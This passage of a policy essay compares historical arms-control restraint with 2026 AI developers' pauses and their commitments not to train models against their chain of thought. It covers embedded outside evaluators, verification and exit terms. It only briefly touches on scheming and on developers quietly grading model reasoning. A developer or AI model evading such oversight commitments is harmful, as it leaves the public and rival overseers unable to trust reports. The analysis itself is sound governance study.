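| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over its findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
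| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on behaviour; early stage | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records of changes to training | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
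| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms tied to the agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The Anthropic terms come mostly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared trade secret leaks. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

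METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. The list of excluded material should not prevent it from checking what graders read, since that does not require knowing a model's architecture. Apollo's work at OpenAI also comes close to this question, because it covers what training rewarded. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

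Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI arrangements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The evaluators are there for short pilots, cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and can speak only to some staff. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The three fired researchers also said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted.

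The companies also choose their evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business is assessing Anthropic, and Accenture has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also paying for the assessment. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

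These arrangements can help the public, but a rival needs to know whether a particular promise still holds, early enough to respond if it does not. A report that appears months later, with some evidence missing, may not be enough. METR could be useful because it works inside both companies and each has some reason to trust it. It would need comparable access to both, and permission to tell one company that the other had broken a shared rule.

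### Size and reward

The available checks are therefore strongest for the size of a training run and weakest for how a developer rewarded its model. This is a problem for an agreement about scheming, because size is only a rough proxy for the danger. Two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days, one with graders that never see the model's reasoning and the other with graders that punish every suspicious sentence in it, and their electricity bills and logs of chip time might look almost identical.

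Developers can choose rules that are easier for outsiders to check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors. The paper also mentions not training against the chain of thought, a safer but more expensive practice, and would leave it to outside risk assessors with employee-level access. It describes that system as the best if it worked, but the hardest to run well.

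The mismatch also makes cooperation harder. Good verification could be almost enough to secure a Stag Hunt-like rule that requires little sacrifice, such as keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning, but it could not by itself sustain a halt that required a lot. A rule that requires little sacrifice may need less checking, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep graders from seeing the reasoning without proof that the other was doing so, and there is no sign that either broke the rule to gain an advantage.

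## What made restraint hold or fail

The biologists of 1974, like Anthropic and OpenAI with their graders, held back without being able to check one another. The nuclear powers could detect most of each other's tests, yet their halt collapsed in under three years. Good checks therefore cannot be the whole reason why conditional restraint lasts. Six cases compare as follows:

| | Naval limits, 1922–1936 | London treaty, 1936–1939 | Nuclear test halt, 1958–1961 | American test halt since 1992 | DNA moratorium, 1974–1975 | AI developers' pauses, 2026 |
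|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on | Number, size and guns of warships | Size and guns of each ship | All nuclear tests, with "test" undefined | Nuclear explosions | Two types of experiment | Certain training runs |
| Condition | Partners' compliance; from 1930, outsiders' building | Outsiders' building | Rivals' restraint | No foreign test | Evidence about hazards | The company's own safeguards |
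| Judge of the trigger | Each party | Each party | Each government | The president | The field's leaders | The company |
| Exit terms | Notice of an increase; two years' notice to leave | Reasons, consultation, three months' wait | Almost none | None once another state tests | A meeting early in 1975 | Whatever the company announces |
| Checks | Declarations, attachés, the press | Exchange of plans, intelligence | Seismographs and air samples | Worldwide sensors | Gossip and publications | A few embedded evaluators |
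| Cost of restraint | Low in the Depression, higher later | Low for members | Rose as new designs waited | Low, with substitutes for testing | Months of delay | Days or weeks |
| Outside powers | France and Italy for smaller ships; Germany | Japan, Germany, Italy | France | China until 1996; India, Pakistan, North Korea | None known at the time | Other developers, American and Chinese |
| Ending | Japan gave notice and the limits lapsed | Parties raised one limit; war ended the rest | Soviet announcement, then a test within two days | Still in force | Graded safety rules | OpenAI resumed; Anthropic's delay runs into January |

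### Verification

None of these halts ended because one party caught another cheating. Japan left the naval treaties by formal notice, and the Soviet Union announced its tests before it began them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) makes the strongest case that verification still matters most. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could have kept the same balance of power for less money, yet such agreements are rare. A government could settle fears of cheating by letting its rival inspect, but the paper argues that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also learn things that would help their side in a war.

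In the model, one state can secretly arm while another watches. The first state keeps an agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not succeeded, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to this one. *G* is what the state would gain by being newly armed, compared with its position if the agreement broke down. *S* is the total saving from avoiding an arms race or war, which the other side can use to reward compliance.

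Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole dispute is worth 100, λ is 0.2, δ is 0.9, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The expected value of cheating is then 6.2. If the agreement saves 20, an 18% chance of noticing an attempt is enough to deter it. If it saves 10, the chance must be at least 61%. If it saves only 6, even certain detection is not enough. A state can raise τ by opening its sites, but what the inspectors learn may tempt the other side to break the agreement.

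Coe and Vaynman find that in several arms races, governments resisted inspections because of what they might reveal. Between the wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they might expose its weaknesses. They argue that limits on battleships succeeded because spies could check them without inspections. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and its obstruction kept other governments suspicious. Khrushchev's refusal to allow more than three inspections a year fits the same pattern.

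The theory explains well why the Geneva talks never produced a complete test ban. It explains the end of the moratorium less well, because it assumes that a state can react quickly when it sees its rival arming. In 1961 the United States detected the Soviet tests at once but could not quickly respond with comparable tests.

The DNA moratorium fits the model better than it first appears to, because a biologist who cheated could gain only a few months. Weak verification may be good enough when cheating brings little gain. If *G* is 10 instead of 40 in the example, the state keeps an agreement that saves 20 even if nobody is checking compliance.

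### Cost

Restraint in nuclear testing lasted longer when it required giving up less. The halt that began in 1958, when weapon designers had no good substitute for an explosion, lasted less than three years. American laboratories now have several substitutes, and the second halt has lasted more than thirty years.

But Congress halted testing before much of the new equipment was available. Subcritical experiments did not begin until five years after the 1992 law. Halting tests while they were still hard to replace probably gave the laboratories a stronger reason to find substitutes.

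How much a country gives up by not testing also does not explain China's public behaviour. China has more to gain from new nuclear tests than the United States, yet it has announced none since 1996. If American officials are right that it has tested in secret, this explanation looks stronger.

Restraint can also be easy to accept because it changes little. According to Naval Gazing, Britain and the United States probably would not have built much larger fleets without the naval treaties, since neither government would have paid for another arms race. During the Depression, the limits may even have helped admirals by giving them a target to ask their governments to meet.

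### Outside powers

Four times, outside powers gave the parties a reason to depart from restraint, and the parties did so in the first two cases. In 1936 Britain responded to European submarine building by keeping old destroyers. In 1938 the members of the new London treaty responded to reports about Japan by allowing themselves larger battleships. The Soviet Union tolerated the French tests that began in 1960, and the United States tolerated China's test in 1993.

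Whether restraint held seems to have depended largely on how much the outsider threatened the parties. Japan's new battleships could outgun every battleship then in service. France and China were still far enough behind that the parties could tolerate their progress.

The parties' own wishes mattered too. The American navy already wanted bigger battleships, so Japan may have given it permission to build them as much as a reason to. India's tests in 1998 also allowed the United States to resume nuclear testing, but President Clinton did not want to.

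### Exit terms and preparation

The American pledge not to test nuclear weapons lapsed at the end of 1959, leaving almost no rules on testing, and the halt later ended completely. In 1938 the members of the London naval treaty raised one limit by an agreed procedure and kept the rest. The exit terms may explain little of this difference, because the treaty members were friends and the nuclear powers were enemies.

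Japan's departure from the Washington treaty is a fairer test of exit terms, because a hostile party followed a good procedure. The other powers had two years' warning and still lost the whole treaty. Exit terms seem to have determined how much warning the other parties received and, where a clause allowed partial withdrawal, how much of the agreement remained, but there is no sign that they kept a determined party from leaving.

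The lack of terms may have prolonged the test halt, because even a small departure by one side would have freed the other entirely. Britain, by contrast, could keep extra destroyers in 1936 without ending the treaty. An escalator clause reduces the consequences of small departures, which probably makes them more common.

Parties prepared for the end of restraint both in cases where it held and in cases where it failed. Soviet scientists prepared for tests in the summer of 1961 while their diplomats were still negotiating. In December 1936 the Japanese navy was reportedly testing 18-inch guns, although a treaty still barred it from putting them on ships. Stanford applied for its patent during the DNA moratorium. None of these acts clearly broke a promise. Secret preparation is a poor predictor of which halts collapse, but it can determine how much damage a collapse does, as it did in 1961.

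### Rivalry, politics and norms

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American government, thought the details of agreements mattered much less than the relations between the countries that signed them. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the more motivated countries are to fight one another, the less interested they are in limiting their arms, so agreements come mainly to countries that hardly need them.

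In a 1982 essay, now in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray argued that American officials treated the arms race as a system they could adjust, when its causes were political. In his view, the Soviet military followed five-year plans and reacted more to the overall level of American defence spending than to any one weapon, so giving up a particular weapon would do little to change what Soviet planners built. He asked whether arms control would have to wait for a major change in Soviet politics, and saw only grounds for pessimism if it did.

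Two recent works from the think tank he co-founded, the National Institute for Public Policy, extend the argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to displace the United States as the leading power and will not accept meaningful limits on the forces they need for that. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that the United States observes even the "spirit" of agreements while its adversaries ignore them when convenient. Her example is the test halt, which she says rivals have not matched. Their alleged tests remain unproven.

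Much of the history supports Gray. The naval agreement that survived in 1938 was among three friendly powers, and Japan left when its aims changed. The Berlin crisis probably determined the timing of the Soviet tests, and the present test halt began just after the Cold War ended. The best counterexamples come from the 1960s. The superpowers banned atmospheric tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and that treaty has outlasted several later periods of hostility.

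In another example from McDonnell, Washington and Moscow settled between 1964 and 1966 how the United States could share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. During the Johnson years, the United States was also fighting communists in Vietnam, with more than 500,000 troops there at the peak. McDonnell attributes the agreement to three conditions: neither side gained an advantage over the other, both were thinking decades ahead about new nuclear powers, and a breach would have been obvious. Nobody could have hidden the arrangement Moscow feared most, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed NATO crews.

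Gray's theory is also hard to refute. Whenever rivals keep an agreement, a defender can say they were not very determined rivals. The theory works best as a warning about a party like Japan in 1934, which wanted to overturn the arrangement.

Other scholars look for the answer in domestic politics. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, argues that instruments can narrow the range of possible risks but politicians decide how much risk to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates her point with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and each side could choose the assumptions about decoupling that suited it.

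Norms and domestic politics best explain the long American restraint after 1998, when the law no longer required it, and they also explain the DNA moratorium well. As Grace points out, the scientists who raised the alarm had no official duty to do so, and nobody enforced the halt. In both cases, people followed a rule partly because their colleagues or allies expected them to.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful mainly because no inspection a rival would accept is good enough to satisfy them. The events of 1963 support this, since the Senate readily approved a treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. But their argument does little to explain cases where a leader wants to leave for other reasons. Khrushchev ended the halt even though he had no legislature demanding more inspections.

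*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that scholars often talk past one another, partly because many insist that arms control has a single purpose. Scholars also talk past one another about why arms control fails, because their theories often explain different stages. Poor verification mostly mattered early, when it kept agreements narrow or prevented them. How long restraint lasted depended more on what a party expected to gain by leaving. Khrushchev expected better warheads and a show of strength from resuming nuclear tests, while a biologist who broke a research moratorium could hope for a few months' lead.

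### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to test this many explanations properly. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six. The cases also influenced one another. The 1936 treaty was a reaction to the rigidity of the Washington treaty, and the memory of 1961 shaped the treaty of 1963.

In all six cases somebody held back, and most are famous enough to have left good records. The six don't include proposals that failed at once, such as Eisenhower's in July 1955 that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, which the Soviet Union refused two weeks later. McDonnell includes this case partly because success alone can mislead. The AI pauses add little, since most lasted only weeks and nobody yet knows whether a developer would accept a more serious loss.

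### Applying the precedents to AI

Researchers began comparing AI with these cases well before the 2026 pauses. Grace wrote her 2015 study of Asilomar to find out whether preparing for AI risks was unrealistically ambitious. She judged the DNA hazards less novel than those of AI, and found that more leading specialists took the DNA hazards seriously. The DNA hazards were also much more immediate, because scientists could have done the feared experiments with equipment they already had. The gap in specialist concern has since narrowed, as senior AI researchers signed the July 2026 petition.

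Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take nuclear weapons as their main guide because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could verify. In one of their examples, inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The comparison weakens here because nobody has an equally objective way to measure whether an AI model will cause harm. The paper also repeats three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified: private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

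Daley borrows methods from the arms control literature but does not think it describes the strategic situation in AI. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might become a permanent monopoly, the leader has no comparable reason to stop. He therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm them, without any caps.

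Even this bargain could get harder as monitoring improves. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* argues in general terms that technology that helps governments monitor an agreement can also help them gain a military advantage. A record of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how fast a country could expand its computing. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and domestic opponents use the doubts to demand more intrusive checks. As a partial remedy, he proposes monitors that reveal only whether a party is complying, but he concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

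Commercial use makes such a design harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley uses their comparison of missiles in silos, which are easy to identify, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A training cluster falls in between. It is a large physical installation, but its chips may serve both customers and intelligence agencies.

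Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic was right to call for a verified slowdown but understated the obstacles. He notes that the company's June essay never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly warns that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the technical question of verification matters.

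### What carries over to training choices

The precedents most closely resemble AI in the role of powers outside the agreement. If Amodei is right that the American lead over China is short, China's position is more like Japan's in 1938 than France's in 1960. An agreement among American developers would then probably reach its trigger early, and an escalator clause would help only if the developers still wanted the rest of the agreement kept.

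The problems of low trust and private preparation also apply to AI. A developer can halt a large training run while its researchers improve the methods for the next one. Rivals would see the halt but not how quickly the developer could resume. A rival relying on OpenAI's late announcement of its restart would have been as badly informed as the US government was in the summer of 1961.

AI development moves much faster than battleship construction did, which makes a notice period harder to set. The *Yamato* took about four years to build, so a three-month wait was roughly a sixteenth of the project. For a leading AI developer, the same wait could be as long as its whole lead over rivals. Short notice would leave rivals little time to respond, but long notice would hurt the party that gave it.

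Arms control institutions have also taken a long time to build. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Baker and colleagues think that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger could speed up cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But the treaty that followed that crisis banned only the tests that countries could already detect from a distance. A crisis can make countries willing to agree without giving them a way to check what graders read.

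The number of parties also matters. McDonnell recommends keeping negotiations small, since one defector is harder to notice and punish in a large group. In the hypothetical Stag Hunt described earlier, a developer needed to be at least two-thirds confident that its one rival would hold back. If it had four rivals, each deciding independently, and any one of them could spoil the result by racing, it would need to be about 90% confident in each. Companies can also split, merge or lose staff to new competitors, which navies seldom do.

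Companies face a legal obstacle that governments did not. The naval powers openly fixed the ratio of their fleets and sent one another their building programmes. Competing companies that fixed their relative output and exchanged production plans would risk an antitrust case. The biologists of 1974 could appeal to colleagues without this risk because they were mostly university scientists rather than rival sellers.

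### Open and quiet exits

Governments usually left these arrangements openly, largely because they could not hide extra battleships or dozens of atmospheric tests. Khrushchev also wanted the world to notice when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Some parties did hide breaches when they could. Italy understated the weight of the *Gorizia*, and Germany lied about the weight of the *Bismarck*.

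The known history probably overstates how common open exits are relative to secret breaches. If parties broke ten promises, five openly and five in secret, and outsiders discovered only one of the secret breaches, historians would know of five open exits and one secret breach. They might conclude that secret breaches were rare.

How a rule on AI training is likely to fail therefore depends on what it covers. A developer would have trouble hiding a much larger pretraining run, so it might prefer to leave the agreement openly or argue about what counts as a run. But it could quietly grade its models' reasoning, or privately redefine the rule to allow this, as Eisenhower did with laboratory experiments.

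Some evidence suggests that developers might change a promise openly instead of breaching it quietly. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly rewrote its promise to pause when it might have tried to interpret the old one loosely. The risk that staff will talk and the legal risk of misleading investors also discourage quiet breaches. But Anthropic faced no formal penalty for changing a voluntary promise. An agreement that punished departure would give a dissatisfied developer more reason to remain a member and cheat.

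Suppose a developer would gain 5 by cheating secretly, but would have a 20% chance of being caught and losing 10. Its expected gain would be 3. Leaving openly would be worth only 4, because rivals could respond sooner. With an exit penalty of 2, the developer would gain 2 by leaving openly, so it would do better to cheat. With a penalty of 0.5, it would gain 3.5 and do better to give notice. Raising the penalty for secret cheating would also help, but only if somebody could discover the cheating. For rules that outsiders can barely check, lenient exit terms may be the easiest way to make departures visible, although they would also make departures more frequent.

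They would not prevent accidents like those that let graders read the chain of thought. A developer that found such a mistake would need to be able to report it without rivals treating the report as an exit from the commitment.
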